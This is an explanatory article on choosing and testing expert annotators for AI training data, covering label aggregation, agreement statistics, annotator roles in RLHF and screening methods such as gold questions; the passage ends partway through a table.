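# Expert annotators for AI training data, and when to keep their disagreements

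## How human judgements become training data

Data annotation means attaching human judgements to the examples used to train or test an AI system. Some annotators are crowd workers, whom companies recruit from a general online workforce without requiring a qualification in the subject. Others are doctors, lawyers or programmers, whom companies hire because the judgement seems to need their training. An annotator answers a question about an item, such as an image, a comment or a pair of chatbot replies. When several annotators answer the same question about the same item, they often disagree.

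How much a difference between annotators matters depends on the item. If a doctor prescribes 15 milligrams of a medicine per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 20 kilograms, one dose contains 300 milligrams, whoever does the sum. But annotators may disagree about how offensive the comment "Nobody over seventy should be allowed to vote" is under a news article. Some readers will see a clumsy political opinion, and others an insult to their parents. Annotators may also disagree about which of two replies is better for a user who tells a chatbot that she lost her job a month ago, hardly sleeps and feels like a burden to everyone. Reply A is warm and asks her what the nights are like. Reply B is brisk, gives the number of a crisis line and suggests that she see a doctor this week.

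### From the annotator to the model

The oldest and simplest form of annotation is the class label, which puts an item into one of a fixed set of categories. The voting comment might be labelled "offensive" or "not offensive", and the dosage question might come with four possible amounts, one of them correct. During training, the model assigns a probability to each category. A program compares those probabilities with the human label and adjusts the model so that the labelled category becomes a little more probable next time. Developers hold back some labelled items for testing and count how often the model's answer matches the label. If the same labelling mistake appears in both the training and test items, the model learns it and the test counts it as correct.

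Developers often collect preference pairs for open-ended text, such as a reply to the distressed user, because no list of categories contains the right reply. A preference pair is two model replies to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. Developers commonly use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and produces a score, which is higher for the sort of reply that annotators chose. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. An annotator who picks Reply B over Reply A therefore has some influence on thousands of later replies that no person reads.

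A rubric breaks the judgement of a reply into a written list of criteria, usually with points for each. For the distressed user, a rubric might give 2 points for acknowledging her feelings, 3 for asking whether she is safe, 3 for naming a source of help and 2 for not offering a diagnosis. Reply A then earns 4 points out of 10 and Reply B earns 5. If the rubric's writer had given 4 points for acknowledging feelings, Reply A would have won 6 to 5. Human judgement therefore enters both when someone chooses and weights the criteria and when someone applies them. Developers use the totals as test results or to guide training. They often have another language model do the grading, in which case most of the expert's contribution is the rubric itself.

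### Five answers to one comment

Suppose five annotators rate the voting comment from 1 (not at all offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive), and they answer 1, 1, 1, 4 and 5. Training requires a target, which can be made from these ratings in several ways. The most common are the majority vote for yes-or-no labels and the average for rating scales (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, 2024).

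| Method | What it does | Result for 1, 1, 1, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Takes the most frequent answer as the only label | 1 |
| Average | Adds the ratings and divides by their number | 2.4 |
| Label distribution | Records the share of annotators who gave each answer | 60% for 1, 20% for 4, 20% for 5 |
| Soft label | Uses that distribution as the training target | Probabilities of 0.6, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2 for the ratings 1 to 5 |

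The majority vote discards the ratings of the two people who found the comment offensive. The average includes them, but 2.4 suggests that the comment is mildly offensive, which none of the annotators thought. The label distribution preserves the split. Training on this distribution as a soft label pushes a model to predict the same split, whereas training on the majority label pushes it towards certainty that the answer is 1.

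For the dosage question, these merits are reversed. If four annotators answer 300 milligrams and the fifth misplaces a decimal point and answers 30, the majority vote gives the correct dose. The average gives the wrong dose, 246 milligrams, and the soft label trains the model to assign a one-in-five probability to a tenfold underdose. Statistical methods that give more weight to annotators with better records also assume that a correct answer exists.

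### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators give the same labels to the same items. Developers measure it because they rarely have anything else to check the labels against. The usual reasoning, set out in *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017), is that a process is reproducible if people working independently from the same written instructions arrive at the same labels, and that labels from a process that isn't reproducible can't be expected to be correct. Reproducible labels may still be wrong, because annotators can share a prejudice. Typically, several people label a sample, and once their agreement is high enough, a single annotator labels the rest.

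Counting matches is a poor way to measure agreement between annotators. Artstein describes a task in which annotators look for passages that report the renaming of a gene. Of more than 19,000 words and other units of text, only about 200 belong to such passages. If two annotators each marked 200 units and had none in common, they would still match on 98% of the text. The match rate also depends on the number of categories. Two people guessing at random will match half the time with two categories, but only a third of the time with three.

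Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. For two annotators it is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two annotators sort 100 utterances from a conversation into statements and requests for information:

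| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 70 of the 100 utterances (20 + 50), so observed agreement is 0.70. Annotator A chooses "statement" 30% of the time and B 40% of the time. If they chose labels at random at those rates, they would both choose "statement" in 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of cases and "request" in 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so chance agreement is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the annotators achieved roughly a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Artstein reports that computational linguists have mostly settled on 0.8 as the threshold for reliable data, with somewhat lower values acceptable in some circumstances.

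Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) describes its purpose as judging how far anyone can trust the data "to represent something worthy of analysis". Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing data, and it can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

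The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is used for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between annotators and random error. It has several forms, and the most important choice here is between absolute agreement and consistency, which Koo and Li (2016) explain in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. The absolute-agreement form measures how closely annotators' scores match, while the consistency form does not count a constant difference between annotators as disagreement.

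The measures give different results when one annotator is consistently stricter than the other. Suppose a strict annotator grades four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient one grades the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 5. They rank the replies identically but never give the same grade to the same reply.

| Measure | Value | Treatment of the one-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | Four plain mismatches |
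| Krippendorff's alpha, with squared distances | 0.71 | Four small disagreements |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | Error |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | Ignored |

Kappa is especially low here because its basic form ignores how far apart the answers are. With plain categories, it penalises a consistent lean slightly less than alpha does. Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each category, so part of the lean goes into the chance term. Alpha pools everyone's answers and counts the whole lean as disagreement. The difference is usually small. In the table of 100 utterances, pooling the answers lowers the result from 0.348 to 0.341. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) treats the two coefficients as mathematically equivalent for two annotators and plain categories, but Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that alpha is close to Scott's pi, an older coefficient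 that also pools the answers.

Artstein and Poesio use the example of an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst to defend both treatments. The two agree less often than like-minded analysts would, so their advice is less reproducible, and a pooled measure reflects this. But when both say "buy", there is more reason to believe them.

For numerical grades, the right form of intraclass correlation (ICC) depends on how the grades will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that, in ratings of attractiveness, a strict rater is acceptable when picking the highest- and lowest-ranked faces but not when picking every face above a fixed score. The same applies to grading chatbot replies against a pass mark. In *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy*, two experts graded programs for five cases on four criteria, and one expert's grades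 were on average 0.40 points higher. The absolute-agreement ICC was still 0.84, which counts as good, although the two experts gave exactly the same grade only 13 times out of 20. With so few grades, the ICC estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.94.

### Why a low figure does not name a culprit

James lists three possible reasons for low agreement about offensive comments: vague instructions, too little training, or a subjective question. The agreement score alone is not enough to tell which reason applies.

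Annotators may disagree because the instructions are unclear. "How offensive is this comment?" could mean offensive to the annotator, offensive to people over seventy, or bad enough for a moderator to delete. The wording of a question changes people's answers even when the material stays the same. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged, for instance, either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features described in the rule.

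Annotators may also disagree because their training differs, not only because some of them are careless. Artstein reports a study in which people read cautious phrases from medical records, such as "possible early pneumonia", and judged how likely the doctor who wrote them thought the illness was. Readers with medical training gave higher estimates than lay readers. Both groups may have done their best, but Artstein thinks the medical readers were probably closer to what the writers meant, because doctors wrote the records for other doctors.

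Low agreement can come from the items themselves, and an overall figure can hide this. In another of Artstein's examples, four annotators rated how coherent a computer character's responses were. Alpha was a respectable 0.786 overall. It was 0.794 for responses that addressed the user's question, but 0.097, barely above chance, for evasive responses, which made up about half the data. The annotators could tell that the evasive responses were mostly incoherent but could not reliably say which were more incoherent than others. Koo and Li add a purely statistical cause. If the items hardly differ from one another, the ICC will be low even when the annotators' errors are small, because there is little real variation to detect.

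When only two annotators label an item and they disagree, their labels don't show whether one of them slipped or the item is truly ambiguous. Artstein therefore recommends using more than two, and cites a study in which 18 annotators worked on the same text. The pattern of their disagreement revealed many more ambiguous passages than they had marked as ambiguous themselves.

Tighter instructions will often raise agreement between annotators, but they may not make the labels more accurate. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) gives an example from a large annotation project whose guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos of the capital counts as evidence that she is located in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule can all agree on this label, even though it is false on one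 clear reading of the sentence.

### One true label, and the challenge to it

Majority voting and the habit of treating low agreement as a defect both rest on an old assumption that each item has one correct answer, the gold label, which annotators sometimes fail to find. Aroyo and Welty, two computer scientists, call this a myth, based on a task in which people identified the medical relation a sentence expressed. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They split over one that reported that, with antibiotics in short supply, wartime authorities used DDT against the insects that carry typhus, which hints that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't say so directly. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement carries information and may point to a poor worker, an unclear sentence or a badly drawn set of categories.

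*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation", which many researchers now use for the disagreement between annotators that remains when more than one answer is plausible, for example because the item is ambiguous or because people honestly see it differently. Plank distinguishes this from error, such as a lapse of attention. She accepts that a single truth makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether a picture contains a bird, but thinks it often fails for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and describe the search for one "ground truth" as a "consensus trap" in which researchers mistake human disagreement for technical noise.

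Aroyo and Welty's claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative goes further than their evidence. Some sentences have several fair readings, but that does not show that every item does. A patient either has a fracture or does not, even if two radiologists read the scan differently, and no split among annotators would make 30 milligrams the right dose for the child. Plank's narrower claim is easier to defend, but an error and a plausible minority view can look the same in a table of labels. Anyone who collects human judgements for an AI system therefore has to decide who is qualified to judge each item, how to test that, and when to keep qualified people's differing answers rather than reduce them to one.

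## What the annotator's judgement is meant to stand for

No one is an expert on every question about a comment, so who a company should hire to label it depends on what the label is for. If the comment is "Nobody over seventy should be allowed to vote", posted on a newspaper's site, a moderator who has worked on the site for years knows best whether it breaks the house rules. A pollster can better find out how many readers it offends, and a woman of eighty can describe what it is like to read it.

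*What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a systematic review of machine-learning publications, found that they often leave "expert" undefined. Some use the word for people whose knowledge comes from their own lives, and others for whoever labelled a gold-standard dataset, even when nobody recorded who that was. The definition matters because calling someone an expert is also a claim that developers should trust that person's knowledge over other people's.

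### Extension, evidence and authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to decide the purpose of annotation before choosing the annotators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot on human preferences through a reward model. Coyne argues that annotators can play three roles in it, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

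Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers. The designers know how they want the chatbot to behave but cannot read every reply, so they hire people to judge the replies as they would themselves. A designer who dislikes a label can overrule it, since the label was only an estimate of her own view.

Annotators who supply evidence know something that the designers don't, and the designers would be irrational to ignore them. The evidence may concern a fact, such as the right dose for a child of 20 kilograms, or what a community thinks, such as how many readers find the voting comment offensive.

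If annotators have authority, the designers have a reason to act on their answers whether or not those answers are correct. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a small legislature. He doesn't think a lone annotator has this authority. The group must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the company must agree, at least implicitly, to be bound by the group's answers. One objection is that annotators usually judge whether a reply is harmful or helpful, which sounds like giving evidence. Coyne replies that many cases are so hard, and many questions so open, that an answer is closer to a vote. The question "Which reply do you prefer?", for example, need not be about any fact.

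Since evidence can be about a fact or about a population, there are four cases. Coyne draws these consequences for each:

| What the answer is | Who qualifies | Suitable wording | Is agreement a fair test? | What should come out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Yes, both with other annotators and with the designers' own gold labels | Usually one answer |
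| Evidence about a fact | People with knowledge of the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Yes, with other annotators | Usually one answer |
| Evidence about what a population thinks | A representative sample, or people who know that population's views well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | No | A label distribution |
| An exercise of authority | A random, representative sample of the public | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | No | Whatever a fair procedure yields, with majority rule as a starting point |

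When annotators are imitating the designers, Coyne treats disagreement as noise around a single target. When they are judging facts, he appeals to the old argument that a majority of independent and fairly reliable judges is more likely to be right than one judge alone. When they represent a population, the spread of opinion is what is being measured. When they have the authority to decide, the question is whether the decision is fair. Majority rule is easiest to defend when people vote on many issues and the losers on one can expect to win on another, so it is harder to defend when the same group is outvoted every time.

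Coyne distinguishes annotators who represent a community from those who are good at detecting its views, but advises against agreement measures for both. That advice suits only the first group. Annotators asked "Do you find this offensive?" serve as a small sample of the public, so they ought to disagree if the public does. The second group answers questions like "Would most people find this offensive?", which has one correct answer, so if two annotators disagree, at least one of them has misjudged the public. Agreement is a fair test for this group, though an actual survey would be a better one.

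Coyne chooses among the roles by looking at what would make an answer correct. Whether a chatbot has stated the right dose is a matter of fact, so he would ask for evidence from people who know. Whether it may repeat offensive words from popular songs depends on community standards, so he would ask for evidence about those standards. Whether its tone should be excited or neutral is a matter of taste, and the company has a claim to decide how its own product talks, so the extension role is enough. His example of authority is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. This is the most contestable of the four examples, because who won is a matter of fact. A public panel could reasonably decide whether the chatbot discusses elections, but its vote can't change who won.

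### Two chatbots and their annotators

Two projects from 2022 show how differently companies have chosen annotators for much the same work. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a screening test with four parts:

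- Applicants flagged "sensitive" text, meaning anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Applicants ranked several replies to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- Applicants wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- Applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

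Ouyang and colleagues looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings and a grade of 6 for the written replies, though they did not apply these cutoffs rigidly. They also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that they are "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", which is almost an explicit description of extension.

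The contractors who passed the test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate, unscreened group from the same suppliers. Screening for agreement with the researchers therefore did not visibly make the annotators more alike, although that wasn't its purpose. The team also split its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. They therefore predicted new people's preferences fairly well, at least for people the same company had hired in the same way.

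Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach to the data for its own assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one set of tasks they chose the more helpful reply, and in another they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one.

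The researchers reviewed the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, without filtering by agreement. They guessed that people who write well and ask interesting questions are also good judges of the answers. When they later checked about 320 items, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. That is a kappa of about 0.26 if two people picking at random would match half the time. The figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 72.6%, because it measures agreement between workers and researchers, while OpenAI's measures agreement among workers.

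Bai and colleagues had a good reason for not using agreement as a filter. They tried having workers review one another's conversations, and found that people who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. As the conversations became more sophisticated, it became harder to say which reply was better. A filter on agreement would therefore have favoured annotators who stuck to easy topics.

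Coyne classes the Anthropic project as evidence, partly because its researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". But the researchers do not say what the crowd was supposed to be wise about. The workers' choices were weak evidence about facts, since workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The choices were also weak evidence about public opinion, because they came from the wrong sample. None of the 28 regular workers who answered Anthropic's survey was over 54, and only 2 of 115 occasional workers were 65 or older. None of the 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey was 65 or older. Neither group could have shown what older readers make of the voting comment, and neither comes close to the representative sample that authority requires.

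### Pipelines that work against themselves

Coyne's main criticism of existing practice is that one stage of a project can undo the work of another, which he calls self-defeat. His hypothetical example is a company that recruits a diverse group to learn which harms different people suffer, and then averages their answers.

Suppose, for example, that ten annotators rate the voting comment from 1 to 5 for harm, and the company has made sure that two of them are over seventy. The eight younger annotators give it 1 and the two older ones give it 5, so the average is 1.8. If the company acts only on averages above 3, the comment passes, as it would have with no older annotators. The older annotators would change the outcome only if they made up more than half the group. A larger group with the same age mix as the population would give a more precise average but the same outcome.

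Coyne finds only minor cases of self-defeat in the two 2022 projects. He says that OpenAI, although it was extending its researchers' judgement, also tested applicants on flagging sensitive speech and asked which groups they could judge it for, as if it wanted independent evidence. The flagging test is a poor example, because it measured agreement with an answer key the researchers wrote. An applicant who flagged a slur that the researchers had missed because they had never heard it would get a lower score. The question about groups is a better example, because OpenAI wanted a team that could together recognise sensitive content in many areas, and it could not legally hire by demographic characteristics.

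One possible defence is that, as Coyne allows, designers may want their chatbot to follow a community's views instead of their own. The right way to extend their judgement is then to hire people who know that community, and OpenAI did say that it wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. But in that case the researchers' own labels were the wrong test of annotators, because the researchers most needed people who would sometimes correct them.

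Coyne faults Anthropic for discussing difficult cases with its regular workers on Slack, which mixed the researchers' judgement into what was meant to be independent evidence. He grants that this may have been necessary in practice. The written guidance went further by including sample replies with the researchers' verdicts, calling one terrible and another great. This is hard to reconcile with letting workers interpret the terms as they saw fit.

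Vague instructions cause a related problem, which Coyne calls fragmentation. If a company asks only for replies that are "harmless", one annotator may apply what she thinks is company policy, another her own conscience and a third her idea of public opinion. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations defined each term at length, so they were more detailed than Coyne implies. But for borderline cases, OpenAI asked annotators which reply they would rather receive themselves. That question is about the annotators' own preferences, although the project was meant to reproduce the researchers' preferences.

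Coyne thinks the most serious failure is a public description that does not match the process. A company can say it deferred to experts or to the public when its own staff chose, corrected and overruled the annotators. If the chatbot then does harm, some of the blame appears to belong to people who never had control.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

An experiment with hate speech shows how much it matters whether annotators know which kind of answer is wanted. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which collects people's own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which has them apply one belief set out in written guidelines. The researchers randomly divided 60 crowd workers into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

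| Instructions | Matching answers | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The third group had a short definition to apply and were asked about criteria, not their own feelings. Yet they agreed no more than the people who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. People with too little guidance seem to fall back on their own views, as we would expect from Coyne's account of fragmentation. The figures exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary posts, because the researchers chose only posts that had already divided an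 earlier set of annotators. The 0.78 is more impressive for that reason. It shows that people could apply the guidelines consistently, though it doesn't show that the guidelines were good.

Röttger and colleagues don't prefer either approach. A social media company that must enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, and a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets that follow neither approach because their instructions are too loose to encode one belief and they have too few annotators to capture a range of beliefs.

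Prescriptive annotation is close to Coyne's extension when the designers write the guidelines. But the rules could come from elsewhere. Coyne mentions projects in which a representative body, rather than the company, chooses the principles for a chatbot. That body then has the authority, and whoever applies its principles extends its judgement. Descriptive annotation suits cases where the annotators' answers serve as evidence about a population. The same answers could also be an exercise of authority if the company had bound itself to follow the result, although the annotators would do nothing differently.

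Neither approach fits well when an annotator's judgement is meant as evidence about a fact, although Röttger and colleagues say their approaches apply to all annotation. A doctor who checks the dose for a child is judging whether it is correct, not reporting a personal belief for a survey or applying the designers' belief. If the guidelines contained the wrong dose, she should say so.

### Can a question about harm be divided?

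Coyne recommends separating a judgement into parts and choosing annotators for each. One example is the question of whether it is harmful to send the warm reply, which has no crisis line, to the woman who has lost her job, hardly sleeps and feels like a burden. Clinicians and people who study suicide prevention should judge the factual question of whether leaving out the number makes her less likely to get help. People who have been in her position can report whether the brisk reply would feel like a dismissal. How much warmth a chatbot should give up for a small gain in safety is a question of value that medical training doesn't settle.

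OpenAI partly made such a division. It originally asked annotators whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the reply contained violent content or denigrated a protected class, though the form still asked whether a reply gave "harmful advice". Anthropic, by contrast, suggested that its regular workers treat factual errors as a kind of harm. When a worker marked a reply as more harmful, the record did not show whether the worker had found a false statement or a cruel one.

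The dress-code experiment mentioned earlier shows a risk in combining separate judgements about features into a judgement about whether a rule was broken. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments, each prohibiting three features. They collected 2,000 items for each rule. For every item, 20 people said only which features were present, and a program recorded a violation if a person had ticked any of them. Another 20 people read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it.

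If identifying features and applying the rule were separate steps, the two methods would give the same result. But the program found more violations than the people did, by less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Leniency in applying the rule does not fully explain the gap, because for 11 of the 12 features, people who could see the rule were also less likely to say that the feature was present. The difference remained when the people who had not seen the rule were told the context of the judgement, for example that the clothes were for an office or a school.

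Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging a violation can't be cleanly divided into finding facts and applying a rule. This counts against letting a program turn factual labels into verdicts. It is a weaker objection to Coyne, who wants separate questions but does not claim that a formula can combine the answers. He concedes that someone must still decide how much weight to give each part, and that this decision requires choosing between extension, evidence and authority. A developer could have a pharmacist check the dose and then show her finding to the people who judge whether the whole reply is acceptable. They would still make a single judgement, but would no longer have to guess at the pharmacology.

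### When lived experience is expertise

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on documenting how annotators contribute to datasets, argues that living close to a problem can qualify someone to label it, much as medical work qualifies someone to label scans. It describes a study in which people from Chicago with ties to the community concerned gave significantly different labels from graduate students of social work, who had trained for the task but had not lived there.

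The difference alone does not show who was right. If the labels were meant to capture what people in that community mean by their words, the residents were better judges, for the same reason that medical readers were probably better at interpreting other doctors' cautious phrases. If the labels were meant to apply a definition from a social-work manual consistently, the students' training would count for more. Röttger and colleagues mention a similar case, in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Someone who grew up with the dialect may know that a phrase is friendly. This is factual knowledge, and adding more outsiders would not supply it.

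Such knowledge has limits. A woman who has been through a depression can say how the brisk reply would have struck her on a bad night, but not whether crisis lines prevent suicides. Other people with the same illness may have welcomed the briskness. A developer who wants to know what people with depression prefer needs to ask many of them, in roughly their real proportions. Coyne argues that a wide range of people matters more than exact proportions when the aim is to find out what could go wrong, because those in a particular situation are often the only ones who can foresee a particular harm. Lived experience matters less when the annotators' judgement is meant to carry authority. A reader over seventy belongs on a representative panel because she is a member of the public, even if she has nothing unusual to report.

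Age, sex or ethnicity is only a rough guide to what someone has experienced. *CrowdWorkSheets* therefore recommends considering whether annotators who will label gender-based harassment have experienced it. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite had women journalists label harassment aimed at them. Companies often test annotators with gold questions, which are items with known answers. Experience of this kind is hard to check that way, because someone has to supply the answers. If the graduate students had supplied them for the Chicago study, the residents would have lost marks wherever they understood something that the students did not.

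## How annotators are tested for expertise

The easiest way to choose an annotator is to read their CV. A medical licence shows that someone once passed the profession's examinations, and a list of past jobs shows that employers were willing to pay them. Either is a good reason to prefer that person to a layperson for judging how much medicine a child needs. But a licence doesn't help a company choose among two hundred licensed doctors.

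### Credentials and years of practice

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether the people with the best reputations give the best answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people working in medicine, ecology, animal and plant health, and related fields. Most groups ranged from relative novices to people with decades of practice. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well each person, including themselves, would answer factual questions about their field. They answered five to ten such questions, discussed the results and answered again.

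The ratings followed the usual signs of status, above all years of experience. People also rated themselves much as their peers did, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Burgman and colleagues measured how far each person's answers were from the truth, so a negative correlation means that highly rated people were more accurate. The correlations between ratings and error ran from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant.

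Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them. Their data don't rule out a weak effect of status, since nine of the twelve correlations are negative and groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to detect a modest relationship. But status was not enough to identify the most accurate person. The group's average answer after discussion was generally at least as good as that of its most highly regarded member.

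Studies in other fields have found similar results. *Measuring Cannulation Skills for Hemodialysis* found a correlation of 0.01 between clinicians' years of experience and an objective score for inserting a dialysis needle. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and their title, employer and age made no clear difference to their performance. The 54 who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the rest, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right.

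Experience improves judgement in some jobs. Burgman and colleagues mention weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right. An annotator who grades a chatbot's medical advice rarely finds out what happened to a patient who followed it, so she could grade for ten years without improving.

### Interviews

The same workshops suggest why interviews are so convincing. In two of them, most participants did not know one another and had only a one-minute introduction to judge by. They still formed consistent opinions about who would do well, but those opinions did not reliably predict who did.

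Companies that hire annotators now often use an AI system to test their expertise. Mercor recruits professionals to help train AI models for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For one listing, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, it asks applicants for a CV, a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer "to assess research and reasoning skills" and a brief paid assessment. The news site Bianet reports that interviewing avatars on such platforms judge the technical depth of an answer but also count "ums" and words per minute, and treat cadence and enunciation as signs of logical thinking. A pharmacist who pauses before she answers, or who learned English as an adult, could therefore lose marks for reasons unrelated to her knowledge of pharmacy.

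According to Bianet, Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. That rate depends mainly on how many people apply, and random selection could produce the same rate. The paid assessment is more informative if it consists of the work the annotator will do.

### Gold questions

Gold questions continue to test annotators after the interview. A company mixes them, unmarked, into the ordinary work and removes people who get too many wrong. The questions catch inattention as well as ignorance.

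A short test measures accuracy only roughly. With ten gold questions and a pass mark of 8, an annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of failing, and one who is right only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing. More questions would separate the two better, but each one costs money and produces no new label. Annotators who talk to one another may also learn to recognise the gold questions.

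On matters of opinion, gold questions, which are scored against an answer key, can remove careful annotators and keep careless ones. Suppose a company wants to know which comments readers find offensive and tests its annotators on ten comments, with a pass mark of 8. The answer key labels eight comments harmless and two offensive. A woman of eighty reads every comment carefully and disagrees with the key only on three jokes about old people, which she finds offensive and the key labels harmless. She scores 7 and loses the job, while a man who clicks "harmless" every time without reading scores 8 and stays on.

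Once a gold question has removed annotators for their opinions, the loss is hard to detect. If 60 of 100 annotators find a comment harmless and 40 find it offensive, a gold question with the answer "harmless" removes the 40, and the remaining 60 agree on similar comments. The company then has a high agreement score and may conclude that the question was easy. For subjective work like this, a gold question should have an answer that doesn't depend on the annotator's opinion, such as whether the comment mentions anyone's age.

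### Agreement with other people

A company can also compare an applicant's answers with those of other annotators, or with its own staff's answers, as OpenAI did when it screened contractors for InstructGPT. This measures agreement, which is the right test when annotators are standing in for the designers. On questions of fact, however, the test is only as good as the people used for comparison. If nine lay annotators approve a reply that recommends antibiotics for a cold and one doctor marks it as wrong, the doctor has the lowest agreement score of the ten. Statistical models that estimate each annotator's error rate without known answers can make the same mistake, because they also start from patterns of agreement.

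An annotator's agreement score also depends on which items they receive. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. The three authors, who are doctoral students, labelled the texts independently, as did 165 crowd workers and 13 AI models, all with the same instructions. In all three groups, disagreement was concentrated in the same texts. An annotator who receives many of the difficult texts will therefore score lower than an equally good colleague who receives easy ones.

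Nakamura and colleagues also found that recent AI models agreed with the doctoral students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and considerably more often than the crowd workers did. An applicant who secretly pastes every item into a chatbot could therefore score higher on such a screening test than one who does the work herself.

### Consistency and discrimination

If an annotator gives the same reply 8 points on Monday and 3 on Thursday, at least one of the grades is wrong, whatever the right grade is. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau built a test around this in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argue that an expert has to give different answers to items that differ, which they call discrimination, and similar answers to items that are alike. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, or CWS, combines the two requirements:

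CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

For numerical grades, each annotator grades every item at least twice. Discrimination is the variance of her average grades for the different items, multiplied by the number of times she graded each one. Inconsistency is the average variance among her repeated grades for the same item. Here are two invented annotators who each grade three replies twice:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
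|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 7 | 12.5 | 0.33 | 37.5 |
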